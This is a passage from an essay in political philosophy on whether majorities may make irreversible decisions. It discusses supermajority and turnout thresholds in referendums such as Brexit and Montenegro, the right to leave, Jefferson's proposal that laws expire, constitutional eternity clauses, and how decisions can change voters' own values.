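Counting every voter in the county equally favours the trial, but most of them would not have had the mosquitoes around their homes. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue that people should have power in proportion to what they have at stake, which would give Key Haven more influence. But about a third of Key Haven's voters wanted the trial, so following its majority would also have overruled a minority. Letting each household decide would not work either, because mosquitoes fly between gardens,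 and Oxitec could not leave out people who refused, as a doctor testing a drug can.

Most members of the district's board had promised to respect the voters' will, according to the Cayman Compass. The board voted three to two to approve a trial outside Key Haven, and in 2021 Oxitec released a newer type of mosquito on other islands. This compromise respected both results, since the county had voted for a trial without requiring that it take place in Key Haven. A decision that affects a whole society usually can't be moved elsewhere to spare those who voted against it.

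The trial was probably reversible. Oxitec had designed the mosquitoes to die out once it stopped releasing them, though CIDRAP reports that many people feared unforeseen environmental harm. Voters can therefore disagree about whether a decision is permanent as well as whether it is wise. If irreversible decisions deserve special treatment, someone has to decide before the vote whether the decision is irreversible.

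### The right to leave

If dissenters can leave, their decision to stay looks more like consent. Locke held that people who had consented only tacitly could sell their land and join another society, but that those who had consented expressly had to remain members for good. David Hume replied in 1748 that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, although he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

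Puryear answers that staying can be voluntary even for people who could not have left, because most philosophers think free action does not require the ability to do otherwise. Locke gives an example in another book. A man wakes in a locked room with someone he is glad to see, and stays willingly without knowing that he could not get out. This may be right about citizens who are content where they are, but dissenters are the people most likely to try to leave.

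Leaving is also easier for a young engineer who speaks three languages than for a farmer or someone who looks after a sick parent, and all of them need a country that will admit them. An irreversible decision may itself make leaving harder. Before Brexit, British citizens who disliked life in Britain could move to France or Spain almost at will. Most lost that right because of the vote, including the Remain voters who were most likely to want it.

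An outvoted region can sometimes leave as a group. In 1972 about 70% of voters in Greenland opposed joining the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, but Greenland had to join with the rest of Denmark. It gained home rule in 1979, voted to leave in 1982 and left in 1985. Leaving resolved the complaint of Greenlanders who had been outvoted within Denmark, but it gave a similar complaint to the roughly 47% of Greenland's voters who had wanted to stay.

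Even when dissenters can easily leave, leaving doesn't give them what they voted for. The family in the flooded valley can move to another valley, but they wanted to stay in their own. People who oppose transforming their society usually want to keep living in it as it is, which they cannot do by emigrating after it has changed. If the effects cross borders, as those of a nuclear accident can, emigrants may not escape them either.

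## Should an irreversible decision need more than a simple majority?

People who lose a vote on an irreversible decision cannot undo it by winning a later vote, so many people think the winning side should need more than a simple majority. Countries have several ways to require this. A supermajority rule requires a share of the votes cast that is well above half, such as 60%. A double majority rule requires a majority of voters and also a majority of regions or member states. A turnout quorum makes the result valid only if a minimum share of the electorate votes, and an approval quorum makes it valid only if a minimum share of the electorate votes in favour.

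### The cost of being outvoted

Rousseau gave two rules for choosing a threshold between a majority of one and unanimity. The graver the question, the closer the winning side should come to unanimity, but the more urgent it is, the smaller the margin may be. He left each state to balance the two rules, which is hard when a question is both grave and urgent.

Condorcet's similar advice follows from his jury theorem, in which a larger majority is less likely to be wrong. If each voter is right with probability p, the odds that the majority is right are p / (1 − p) raised to the power of the winning margin in votes. With p = 0.51, a margin of 100 votes makes the majority right about 98% of the time, whether the vote was 100 to 0 or 5,050 to 4,950. This supports requiring a larger majority on a jury of twelve, but the margin in a national vote is usually many thousands, so almost any majority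 would be large enough. Real voters tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a narrow result less reassuring, but then we can no longer use the formula to work out how large the majority should be.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a more general method in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which questions will come up. A higher threshold makes it less likely that others will impose a harmful decision on her, and under unanimity they never can. It also makes agreement slower and harder to reach, because each person whose vote is needed can hold out for a better deal. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the expected harm from others' decisions and the time and effort needed to reach agreement.

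Suppose, for example, that the harm from being outvoted is a × (1 − q)² and the burden of reaching agreement is b × q², where q is the share of votes required. Their sum is lowest when q = a / (a + b). If a and b are equal, the best threshold is one half. If being outvoted becomes twice as harmful, the best threshold rises to two thirds. An irreversible decision plausibly makes being outvoted more harmful, because the losers cannot recover what they lost.

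I made these curves simple so that they have one lowest point, but real costs may not behave so well.

*The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) points out that if the curves had different shapes, the total could be lowest under unanimity, under individual choice, or at several thresholds equally.

The political scientist Douglas Rae objected that the method favours high thresholds only if an unwanted decision does more harm than failing to get a needed one. In 1969 he showed that if the two are equally bad, simple majority is best, because it gives people the lowest chance of being on the losing side.

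### What waiting is worth

Waiting lets people learn more about how an irreversible project would affect them. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) studies how this changes the best majority threshold. In the model, an electorate can start a project now or vote on it again in a second period. In each period, people who benefit gain 1 − c and everyone else loses c. Voters know whether they benefit now, but not whether they will later.

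Suppose c is 0.8 and everyone has an even chance of benefiting in the second period. Someone who benefits now gains 0.2 and then expects to lose 0.3, so she expects to lose 0.1 overall if the project starts now. If she waits under simple majority rule, there is a 50% chance that voters will approve the project next time, so she expects to lose about 0.15. She therefore votes for a project she expects to make her worse off. If the project needs two thirds of a large electorate, it will almost certainly fail next time, so she expects to lose almost nothing by waiting and votes no.

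If c is 0.2, the effect is reversed. Someone who loses from the project now would still gain 0.1 overall from starting it, but under simple majority she does better by waiting, which is worth about 0.15. Under a two-thirds rule, waiting probably means never getting the project, so she votes yes now. A higher threshold can therefore help a good project pass. Messner and Polborn find that when all values of c are equally likely, the best threshold is between about 63.6% and two thirds. Without the option to wait, the best threshold is a simple majority.

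Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit: A Comparison of Dynamic Voting Games with Irreversible Options*, model an electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to leave for good or stay for now. The share of people who would gain from leaving changes from one vote to the next, for example because of a recession. They find that a threshold for leaving that is too low can do much more damage than one that is too high. Voters who expect the country to leave soon anyway see little point in staying, so they vote on their present interests and bring about the exit they expected. This can happen even if everyone would be better off never leaving, but a high enough threshold prevents it.

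Both models depend on people's interests changing between votes. Moldovanu and Rosar note that if each person's gains and losses stay the same, a simple majority gives the best result. The models also depend on voters learning something while they wait. If Paul is right that people learn what a transformative choice is like only by making it, a country may know little more after ten years of waiting, unless another country has already made the choice.

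### Equal votes and blocking minorities

A supermajority rule breaks the condition in Kenneth May's theorem requiring equal treatment of both options. Under a 60% rule, one vote against a change cancels one and a half votes for it, and under a two-thirds rule it cancels two. A double majority also breaks the condition requiring equal treatment of voters. If leaving the EU had needed a majority in three of the UK's four nations, a vote in Northern Ireland could have mattered far more than a vote in England, which has about thirty times as many voters.

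The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that simple majority rule protects minorities best, although protecting minorities is the usual argument for higher thresholds. In a legislature where three parties have three, three and two seats, any two parties can pass a law if it needs five votes, so the smallest party is as useful a partner as the others. If a law needs six votes, the two larger parties can pass it together but neither can pass it with the smallest party alone, which leaves the smallest party with nothing to bargain with. If a law needs seven votes, all three parties must agree, so any party that benefits from the existing law can block a change.

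McGann proves more generally that as the threshold rises, the set of outcomes that a given person cannot help to overturn stays the same or grows. Someone who does not know which group she will belong to and wants to avoid being stuck with a terrible outcome should therefore choose simple majority rule. American history offers some support for this argument, since Southern senators used the filibuster, which only a supermajority could end, to block civil rights laws.

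This argument is strong for ordinary legislation but much weaker for irreversible decisions. McGann argues that minorities are safe under simple majority rule because they can find new partners and overturn a bad law. No coalition can overturn an irreversible decision, whatever the threshold. A referendum also gives a minority little chance to trade its support for concessions, because the text is already fixed.

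Melissa Schwartzberg argues in *Counting the Many* (2013) that supermajority rules are arbitrary. There may be good reasons to require more than half, but they do not explain why a constitution should require two thirds rather than three fifths. If an indigenous group wins 62% support for official recognition of its language and the threshold is two thirds, the proposal fails, and nobody can give the group a reason for setting the threshold there.

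Other legal limits are arbitrary in the same way. Nobody can show that people become fit to vote at exactly 18, but a country needs some voting age. An arbitrary threshold is easier to accept if legislators choose it before anyone knows which side it will help. But that timing does little to reassure the indigenous group if the people who chose the threshold already had their own language recognized.

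### Qvortrup and Trueblood's case for thresholds

Qvortrup and Trueblood (2023) argue in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums* that higher thresholds can serve equality. They limit their case to binding referendums on constitutional questions. Like Offe, they worry that a referendum leaves nobody accountable and that its result is hard to undo. The losing side in a referendum also gets nothing, whereas parties that do badly in an election can still join a coalition or win concessions in parliament.

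Qvortrup and Trueblood think equality requires that people have the same standing in their community, which equal votes do not guarantee. In their example, 51% of a country speaks one language and 49% another, and the larger group votes to abolish the smaller group's language rights. Everyone has one vote, but the outcome depends on the size of the groups. Requiring a majority in each group would prevent this. They therefore favour double majorities in deeply divided societies and think a turnout quorum is defensible in every binding constitutional referendum.

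A turnout quorum would not always expose a division between communities. In Northern Ireland's 1973 referendum on staying in the UK, almost 99% of the nationalist community reportedly refused to vote. Turnout was still about 59%, enough to meet a 50% quorum. Only a rule that counted the communities separately would have shown that one of them had rejected the vote.

Critics worry that higher thresholds make change almost impossible. Qvortrup and Trueblood reply that 228 of the 413 referendums Switzerland held between 1866 and 2015 were defeated, but only nine of those because of the double majority. In Australia, where an amendment needs a national majority and a majority in four of the six states, voters have approved only five of 24 proposals since 1945. Qvortrup and Trueblood attribute just two of the failures to the double majority, both on holding elections for the two houses of parliament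 at the same time. The first won 62% of the national vote in 1977 but carried only three states.

The Australian count is too low because it omits two proposals from 1946 that won narrow national majorities but failed in three states. Even four failures would be a small share, but these figures include only proposals that reached a vote. A government that expects to lose in the smaller states may weaken a proposal or never make it.

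They reply to Schwartzberg that the right rule depends on the context, and that we should ask whether it gives people equal standing. This test helps decide whether a country needs a double majority but doesn't help much in choosing between 60% and two thirds, so her objection still applies to ordinary supermajorities.

### How to win by staying at home

The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, published a code of good practice on referendums. The code (Venice Commission, 2007) recommends against requiring a minimum turnout or a minimum share of registered voters in favor, and it makes no exception for constitutional questions. The Commission thought a turnout requirement treats people who abstain as if they had voted no, and an approval requirement risks a political crisis if most people who vote support a proposal that then fails.

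The Commission changed part of this advice in the Council of Europe's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022). It now accepts the rare use of an approval quorum or a special majority on matters of "fundamental constitutional significance", such as secession or a change from a parliamentary to a presidential system. It also accepts double majorities in federal and regional states. But it still advises against turnout quorums, the one device that Qvortrup and Trueblood would defend in every binding constitutional referendum.

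In the Commission's example, 48% of the electorate supports a proposal, 5% opposes it and 47% intends to abstain. If the opponents vote, turnout is 53% and they lose by 48 to 5. If they stay at home, turnout is 48% and the proposal fails to meet a 50% quorum. A vote against the proposal can therefore help it pass, which breaks May's condition that a vote should move the result towards the side it supports.

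Qvortrup and Trueblood answer that abstaining does not mean the same as voting no, and that missing a quorum has a different political effect from losing the vote. Both points are fair, but opponents still have a reason to stay at home. Qvortrup and Trueblood also see turnout rules as a defence against manipulation, and mention that the Nazis abolished a rule requiring half of all registered voters to approve a constitutional amendment. That rule was an approval quorum, which provides the same defence without rewarding a boycott, because staying at home hurts a proposal no more than voting against it. Taiwan's 2025 nuclear vote failed under this type of rule.

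### Thresholds in practice

Montenegro voted on independence from its union with Serbia in 2006. The EU, which mediated between the two sides, proposed that independence should need 55% of the vote and a turnout above 50%. Independence won 55.5%, roughly 2,000 votes more than it needed. Both sides had accepted the rule beforehand, so everyone knew what the result meant. But if the majority had been slightly smaller, Montenegro would have stayed in a union that most voters wanted to leave.

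In 1979, Scots voted on whether to have their own assembly. About 51.6% of voters said yes, but they made up only a third of the electorate. Devolution did not proceed because the law required 40% of the electorate to vote yes, according to the Scottish Parliament's summary of UK referendums. People who had died or moved away but were still on the register in effect counted as no votes. In 1997, 74% of voters backed a parliament, or about 45% of the electorate. The earlier threshold had delayed devolution for nearly twenty years, but the new parliament began with much broader support.

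In British Columbia, a new electoral system needed 60% of the vote in 2005, as well as majorities in 60% of constituencies. It won majorities in almost every constituency but just under 58% of the vote, so it failed. When the province voted again in 2009, only 39% supported the new system. The first majority may have been shallow, or the second campaign may have been worse for reformers.

Denmark came even closer in 1939. About 92% of voters approved a new constitution, but they made up 44.5% of the electorate, and the law required 45%. A different constitution passed in 1953 with the support of 45.8% of the electorate and lowered the requirement. According to *Referendums in Europe*, a Venice Commission study, an amendment now needs approval from 40% of the electorate.

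Canada has a threshold for secession referendums but has not fixed it as a percentage. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, sovereignty lost by about 54,000 votes. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in the *Secession Reference* (1998) that Quebec could not leave on its own authority, but that a "clear majority" on a clear question would oblige the rest of the country to negotiate. The court left politicians to decide what counts as clear. Under the Clarity Act of 2000, the House of Commons makes that decision after the vote, considering the size of the majority, the turnout and anything else it finds relevant.

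Spiked's *A warning from Canada* (2019), a hostile opinion piece, objects that the Commons could reject any result it disliked. The Federal Trust's *Lessons from Canada* treats the same flexibility as an advantage because it would have let British MPs consider how each nation voted on Brexit. Spiked has the better argument on timing. If MPs set the threshold after they know the result, the losing side will not believe they chose it fairly. Qvortrup and Trueblood also think that a dispute over what counts as a majority is more dangerous than a failure to reach a known threshold.

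The Brexit referendum would have had a different outcome under many of these rules.

| Rule | Where it applied | Leave result in 2016 | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of votes | UK, 2016 | 51.9% | Yes |
| 55% of votes | Montenegro, 2006 | 51.9% | No |
| 60% of votes | British Columbia, 2005 | 51.9% | No |
| Turnout above half | Montenegro, 2006 | 72.2% | Yes |
| 25% of electorate in favour | Taiwan, 2025 | 37.4% | Yes |
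| 40% of electorate in favour | Scotland, 1979; Denmark today | 37.4% | No |
| 45% of electorate in favour | Denmark, 1939 | 37.4% | No |
| Majority of voters and of regions | Switzerland, Australia | 51.9%, two of four nations | No |
| "Clear majority" | Canada | 51.9% | MPs would decide |

Leave would have needed about 1.2 million more votes to reach 40% of the electorate. It might still have won under that rule, because the campaigns might have gone differently. Qvortrup and Trueblood think a threshold could have made the result more authoritative and avoided years of argument. That seems likely if Leave had reached the threshold, but if it had won 52% of the vote and still lost, the argument would probably have been worse. Moldovanu and Rosar report that before the vote Nigel Farage, then leader of the UK Independence Party, said even an ordinary 52–48 defeat would be "unfinished business".

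The UK's 1975 vote to stay would have done much better, meeting every numerical rule in the table except Denmark's old one. About 67% of voters supported membership, with majorities in all four nations, and those supporters made up 43% of the electorate. However, the UK had joined in 1973 without a referendum, so a threshold for leaving would have protected a status quo that voters had endorsed only after it existed.

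### When refusal is permanent too

A supermajority threshold helps whoever prefers the present arrangement, and which side that is can change quickly. If changing the UK's relationship with the EU had always required 60% of the vote, the 48% who voted Remain would have kept the country in. Now that it has left, the same rule would keep it out, even though 55% of Britons told YouGov they wanted to rejoin.

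The philosopher Gerald Gaus defended a bias against new laws on moral grounds. He thought passing a law that should not pass was worse than failing to pass one that should, because laws coerce people and coercion needs a justification. Ganghof (2012), in *Does public reason require supermajoritarian democracy?*, replies that existing laws coerce people too. A bill to cut a tax rate from 80% to 20% might greatly reduce coercion, but under a supermajority rule it would face the same obstacle as a bill to raise the tax. A bias towards existing law therefore needs its own justification.

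The same reasoning applies to irreversible harm. Suppose a town is voting on a barrier across its estuary. The barrier would permanently destroy a salt marsh, but without it the sea will permanently flood the old harbour. If 57% want the barrier and the rule requires 60%, the other 43% can block it, and the harbour will flood. The rule protects the marsh more than the harbour only because flooding is what happens if nobody acts. Requiring 60% for either option would not help, because neither would get 60% and the harbour would still flood.

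Moldovanu and Rosar consider a rule under which staying also becomes permanent if it wins by a large enough margin, while a close result leads to another vote. This treats the two options more equally and makes the exact threshold for leaving less important. But it works only if there is time to vote again, which the town may not have.

The case for a higher threshold is therefore strongest when voters who refuse a change can still adopt it later and are likely to learn something in the meantime. The case weakens as refusal becomes harder to undo, and if both options are equally permanent, there is no good reason to depart from May's equal treatment. In many decisions, refusal is easy to reverse at first but becomes more permanent over time. The town, for example, might have ten years before it must begin the barrier. Following Rousseau's rule about urgency, it could require 60% at first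 and lower the threshold as the deadline approaches, but supporters who expect to win with 51% in the final year would then have little reason to compromise earlier.

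## May a majority bind the majorities that come after it?

In 1984, Claus Offe, who later criticized the Brexit referendum, and the political scientist Bernd Guggenberger published a collection of essays called *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy"). West Germans had spent years demonstrating against nuclear plants and missiles that their elected representatives had approved, and the contributors asked when a majority decision is legitimate. According to *Claus Offe (1940–2025)* (Stein 2026), Offe, a founding member of the Green Party, thought majority rule had become doubtful as a general principle because industrial growth shifts its ecological damage into the future.

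The losers of an ordinary vote may win a later one, which gives them a reason to be patient and the winners a reason for restraint. Neither reason applies when nobody can undo the decision. Guggenberger, Offe and others concluded that majority rule is acceptable only while the minority can later become the majority and reverse the decision. Requiring a larger majority doesn't meet this condition, because a decision with 90% support can be just as permanent as one with 51%.

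Nuclear energy was their standard example. Offe wrote that radioactive waste, like a fact of nature, would shape the lives of future generations for thousands of years. In his essay in the same book, *Technische Eingriffe in die Natur als Problem der politischen Ethik* (1984), the philosopher Robert Spaemann asked what side effects a state may expect people to put up with when it allows nuclear fission or genetic engineering.

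Offe put decisions about weapons in the same category, but that example now looks weaker. In November 1983 the West German parliament voted 286 to 226 to accept new American nuclear missiles. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap them, and by 1991 they were gone. The demonstrators could still answer that they feared a nuclear war, which would have been irreversible.

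### The trains to Gorleben

*Conflicting conceptualisations of 'democracy' in the German Bundestag during the anti-nuclear demonstrations*, by the historian Miina Kaarkoski, examines debates from 1995 to 2001 about trains carrying nuclear waste to an interim store at Gorleben, in Lower Saxony. In March 1997 tens of thousands of people tried to stop one of these trains, and the government sent 30,000 police. Most politicians in the governing parties rejected the demonstrators' case.

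The interior minister, Manfred Kanther, said that a violent minority must not change a policy that a parliamentary majority had lawfully adopted. Guido Westerwelle, a Liberal, told opponents to change the policy through democratic institutions. The Greens replied that a decision could be legal without being legitimate. Their leader in parliament, Joschka Fischer, claimed that without decades of protest Germany would have had twice as much nuclear capacity and less democracy.

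These speakers argued more about violence and the rule of law than about permanence. The law professor Reinhold Zippelius had already given a fuller answer in *Zur Rechtfertigung des Mehrheitsprinzips in der Demokratie* (1987). By his account, the critics held that citizens accept majority rule for normal questions but not for questions of survival. Zippelius disagreed, because a society most needs a binding procedure for the issues people might fight a civil war over, and those are rarely minor. And if the majority may not decide, some minority has to, on the ground that it knows better, which other minorities can also claim.

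This is a good answer to who should decide, but it doesn't show that they may decide anything. Zippelius himself defends majority rule as a process of trial and error, in which decisions stay open to revision and a minority may later become the majority. Part of that defence doesn't apply to irreversible decisions.

The Greens entered the federal government with the Social Democrats in 1998 and negotiated an end to nuclear power. After several changes of policy, Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. But French plants had been reprocessing German fuel, and in 2000 France refused to accept any more until Germany took its waste back. The Green environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, said international law left the government no choice, and two more trains carried waste to Gorleben in 2001. Westerwelle was right that opponents could change the policy by winning elections, but Offe was also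 right, because winning did not free them from the waste or from their predecessors' contracts.

### Repealing a law and undoing its effects

Almost every decision leaves lasting effects. If parliament repeals a bad school reform after four years, the children who went through it do not get those years back. If majorities could decide only what their successors could completely undo, they could decide almost nothing. They could not even refuse to build nuclear reactors, since the country may burn more coal instead, and some of the carbon dioxide will stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years.

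The argument therefore needs a narrower idea of reversibility. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, separates the power to change a law from the power to reverse its consequences. Parliament can quickly repeal a law that permitted nuclear power, but the waste will remain. The political scientist Adam Przeworski wrote that "the essential feature of democracy is that nothing is decided definitively". Andrae thinks this means little unless later majorities have both powers.

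Andrae also distinguishes effects that nobody can reverse from those that people could reverse only at a prohibitive cost. Replacing a currency or turning a planned economy into a market economy usually has effects of the second kind. A high cost is not necessarily prohibitive. Berlin spent more than €100 million dismantling the Palace of the Republic, the former East German parliament building, but a whole country can afford that. A later majority also doesn't have to restore exactly what was there before. If Stuttgart regretted demolishing part of its old railway station, Andrae suggests, a faithful copy would be nearly as good.

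Most ordinary laws fall outside this argument because a later parliament can change them for the people who come next. It cannot give pupils back the four years they spent in a bad school, but it can give the next class a good one. It can do nothing comparable for the generations that inherit nuclear waste.

Even so, an absolute bar on irreversible decisions would work badly, because refusing a change can be permanent too, as in the town with the estuary barrier, and enforcing the bar would mean overruling the majority. The philosopher Hans Jonas considered whether a benevolent tyrant might have to replace democratic institutions to avert a catastrophe. *Democratic majority principle in trouble?* (2020) rejects that idea but leaves room for occasionally suspending majority rule in conflicts over sustainability. This raises Zippelius's question again, since whoever could suspend majority rule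 would have more power than the majority. It seems better to set stricter requirements for irreversible decisions, such as more time or evidence, than to take those decisions away from voters.

### Laws that expire after nineteen years

Unlike present-day dissenters, people who are not yet born cannot campaign or vote, although they may live with the decision much longer.

Thomas Jefferson defended the rights of later majorities in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He thought it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but must not use it up or burden it for the next. From French mortality tables he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years. He concluded that a majority of those adults could bind the country for nineteen years at most, after which every law and constitution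 should expire, and that no generation should borrow more than it could repay in that time.

Jefferson expected people to ask why the power to repeal laws was not enough. He answered that repeal is difficult because representatives can be corrupt and private interests obstruct it. If a law expires automatically, those who want to keep it have to find a majority.

Madison disagreed, replying that some debts, such as those incurred to win independence, mainly benefit later generations, who can fairly be asked to help pay. He also feared that property would lose its value as all the laws protecting it neared their expiry date. People also come of age every day rather than a generation at a time, so any constitution starts to govern people who had no say in it almost as soon as it takes effect.

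Jefferson's rule would make laws easier to change but would not reverse what people had done under them. As president, he bought Louisiana from France in 1803, roughly doubling the size of the United States. No later generation has had a realistic chance to hand it back, and the people already living there had no vote on the purchase. His limit on debt comes closer to addressing this problem, since it concerns what one generation leaves to the next.

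Offe doubted that goodwill would protect distant descendants. Andrae reports that Offe thought people might care about descendants they could expect to meet, their great-grandchildren at most. Nobody born later can blame or punish them.

### Learning before an irreversible step

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that uncertainty gives people a reason to hold back from an irreversible step, even if they do not mind taking risks. Suppose a step is equally likely to gain a country 10 or lose it 8. Acting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average. If waiting would lose the country 1 but reveal which result to expect, it could then take the step only if the result was good. Waiting would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4 on average.

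Waiting has the advantage because it avoids a loss that the country could not undo. If the country could try the step and back out of a bad result after losing only 2, acting now would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, the same as waiting. If it lost less than 2 by backing out, trying the step first would be better than waiting.

Waiting helps only if the country can learn something without taking the step. If it learns nothing, it faces the same gamble later and has lost 1 to the delay, so waiting is worth 0. Suppose instead that it gets evidence that is right with probability r, whichever result is coming, and follows it. Waiting is then worth 9r − 5. With r = 0.6 that is only 0.4, which is less than acting at once. Waiting is the better choice only if the evidence is right more than two thirds of the time.

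How much a country can learn depends on the question. Sweden's nuclear waste company tested its storage method in a tunnel more than 400 metres underground without putting any spent fuel there. Engineers learned a good deal about copper, clay and groundwater, although no experiment can run as long as the fuel must stay isolated. If Paul is right, people can't learn what living with the result of a transformative choice will be like by studying it further. They may still learn about its costs and dangers, which could be enough to settle the matter.

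The people who lose by waiting may also not be the people it protects. Suppose today's voters would receive the gain of 10, while people living two centuries from now would bear the loss of 8. If today's voters count only their own gains and losses, acting now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 4. They will vote to act, even though waiting is much better counting everyone's gains and losses.

### A delay that one third of parliament could demand

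In *Constitutional Experiments*, the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli (2009) proposes letting one third of legislators delay a bill if they believe it could seriously harm future generations. They could either postpone its final passage until after the next election or demand a referendum, which would take place one to two years later.

The minority would first have to present a plausible case that the bill was dangerous. The bill's supporters would then have to show that it was not, and they could ask a constitutional court to reject the delay. The plan's main attraction is that it gives nobody a permanent veto, because a simple majority, either in parliament or in the referendum, would still make the final decision. Stein explains that Offe suggested similar devices, including moratoria and compulsory repeated decisions, to make politicians consider distant effects.

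Ekeli compares his plan with several others. The political theorist Andrew Dobson would reserve some seats in parliament for representatives of future people and let environmental groups elect them. Members of those groups would have two votes each, while everyone else would have one. Stein once proposed an ecological council that could delay laws, with members serving a single nine-year term. Ekeli objects that parliament would elect the council, so the parties would probably fill it with their allies. Israel created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2001 but later abolished the post.

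Ekeli admits that the people these representatives speak for can't choose or dismiss them. An anonymous referee raised a harder objection, that a selfish majority would never adopt the rule, and if it did, it would wait and then pass the bill. Ekeli replies that people's preferences are not fixed and that a long public debate may change them. That may be true of some voters, but even after hearing all the evidence, those in the example above would still prefer to act unless the debate made them care about people living two centuries from now.

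Denmark has a similar rule, though not for the sake of future generations. Under its constitution, one third of the members of parliament can send most types of bill to a referendum. They have done this once, in 1963, over four laws on the use and ownership of land. Voters rejected all four, including a law to protect nature. Ekeli's court might have refused a referendum on that law. But a minority could also argue that an expensive conservation law would leave future people poorer, and judges would then have to decide what future people need. Ekeli's rule also applies only to new bills, so it would not help when the danger comes from a parliament's failure to act.

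### Voting to stop voting

A majority could also bind its successors by abolishing elections. John Stuart Mill discussed an individual's version of this choice in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people should generally be free to make their own decisions, even bad ones, but that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. He wrote that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free", because we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and this choice would end it.

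Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery is stronger when applied to an electorate. A person who sells himself gives up only his own freedom, whereas a majority that abolished elections would also take the vote from those who opposed it and from their children. Even if all adults agreed, they could consent only for themselves.

Voters can hand over a great deal of power without going this far. In 2003 about 64% of voters in Liechtenstein approved a constitution that strengthened their prince, who can veto laws, even those that voters passed in a referendum. In 2012 they refused to limit that veto. But the constitution also lets citizens start a procedure to abolish the monarchy, and the prince cannot veto the result. Mill's argument doesn't count against an arrangement like this as long as that procedure would work in practice.

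Germany's parliament can amend most of the country's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, with two thirds of the votes in each chamber. But Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy or the division of the country into states. Andrae notes that most German lawyers think parliament cannot get around the clause by repealing it first. An earlier example is North Carolina's constitution of 1776, which said that its declaration of rights "ought never to be violated on any pretense whatsoever".

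The eternity clause itself binds later majorities, and the Germans of 1949 never voted on it in a referendum. Jefferson would presumably have had it expire after nineteen years. Zippelius defends it by arguing that majority rule assumes everyone has equal moral standing, so a majority cannot legitimately use its power to deny that standing. Chaloupek (2004), reviewing Offe's *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, reports that Offe took a similar view, claiming that majorities can decide legitimately only within a framework they cannot change.

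This justifies protecting elections and equal citizenship, because the clause removes one option to keep the others open. It doesn't justify protecting the German states. France has no equivalent of them and is still a democracy, so a German majority that wanted to abolish them would not be attacking the basis of majority rule. The Basic Law can still be replaced. Under Article 146, it will lose its force when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, though lawyers disagree about whether the eternity clause would limit that constitution too.

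An eternity clause also cannot stop a majority from leaving its successors with little to decide. A government could sell the ports and the water supply on terms no successor could afford to reverse, borrow as much as lenders would allow, and sign fifty-year contracts. Elections would continue, and the opposition might win the next one. Andrae describes the extreme case as an empty set of options, in which later voters keep the formal right to change course but cannot afford any alternative.

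## Whose values count when a decision changes the voters?

Later majorities may judge a decision by values they hold only because of it. In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau faced this problem in asking how a people could found a state. He thought good laws turn self-contained individuals into citizens who care about the common good. He also thought nobody has the right to impose such laws, because only a free vote of the people can make them binding. But good laws demand constant sacrifices, and people who have never lived under them think mainly of their own interests. Rousseau wrote that "the effect would have to become the cause", because to vote for the laws, people would already need the public spirit that the laws are meant to give them.

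Rousseau's solution was a legislator, someone who drafts the laws but has no power to enact them. Lycurgus, for example, resigned the throne before he gave his country its laws. A legislator cannot force people to accept the laws or persuade them by argument, so Rousseau expected legislators to claim that the laws came from the gods. That might win the vote, but people who vote for a law because of an invented divine command have not given informed consent. Rousseau admitted that any impostor could buy an oracle, and answered that only wise laws last. But unwise laws might also last if they shape the people living under them.

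### A bridge to the mainland

The same difficulty can arise when a vote changes an existing people rather than founding a new one, as most votes do. Suppose an island's 1,000 voters are deciding whether to build a bridge to the mainland, and 600 oppose it, mostly because they like being cut off. If they build it, many people will find work and friends on the mainland, and ten years later 700 will be glad of the bridge. If they don't, the same 600 will still be glad they refused. Either way, most voters will later approve of the decision.

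If we count only the values people have now, the bridge loses by 600 to 400. This approach is simple and respects the people who have to decide, but ignoring future values can be foolish. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety, so he should keep his money.

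One could reply that Erik's values never change, because he wants to enjoy himself at every age and only the things he enjoys will be different. Pettigrew accepts this about Erik but not about people whose deeper commitments change, and the islanders are more like those people. An islander who values isolation may not see it merely as a source of enjoyment, and may dread becoming someone who no longer cares about it.

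### Being glad afterwards

We could instead ask whether people will approve of the decision later. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options, such as listing a cafeteria's healthiest dishes first. Under their test, a nudge is acceptable if the people it influences end up better off "as judged by themselves".

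The test works well for customers who already wanted to eat healthily. But Sunstein (2017) accepts in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that it is ambiguous in some other cases, where the nudge itself produces the later preference. Paul and Sunstein (2025) reach the same conclusion about transformative choices in *As Judged by Themselves*, because people might be happy with either option. On the island, the bridge passes the test with 700 people and refusing it passes with 600.

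The bridge's higher approval, 700 people rather than 600, is not enough reason to choose it, because the difference may only reflect how thoroughly the bridge changes people. A regime that filled its schools with propaganda might win the approval of 950.

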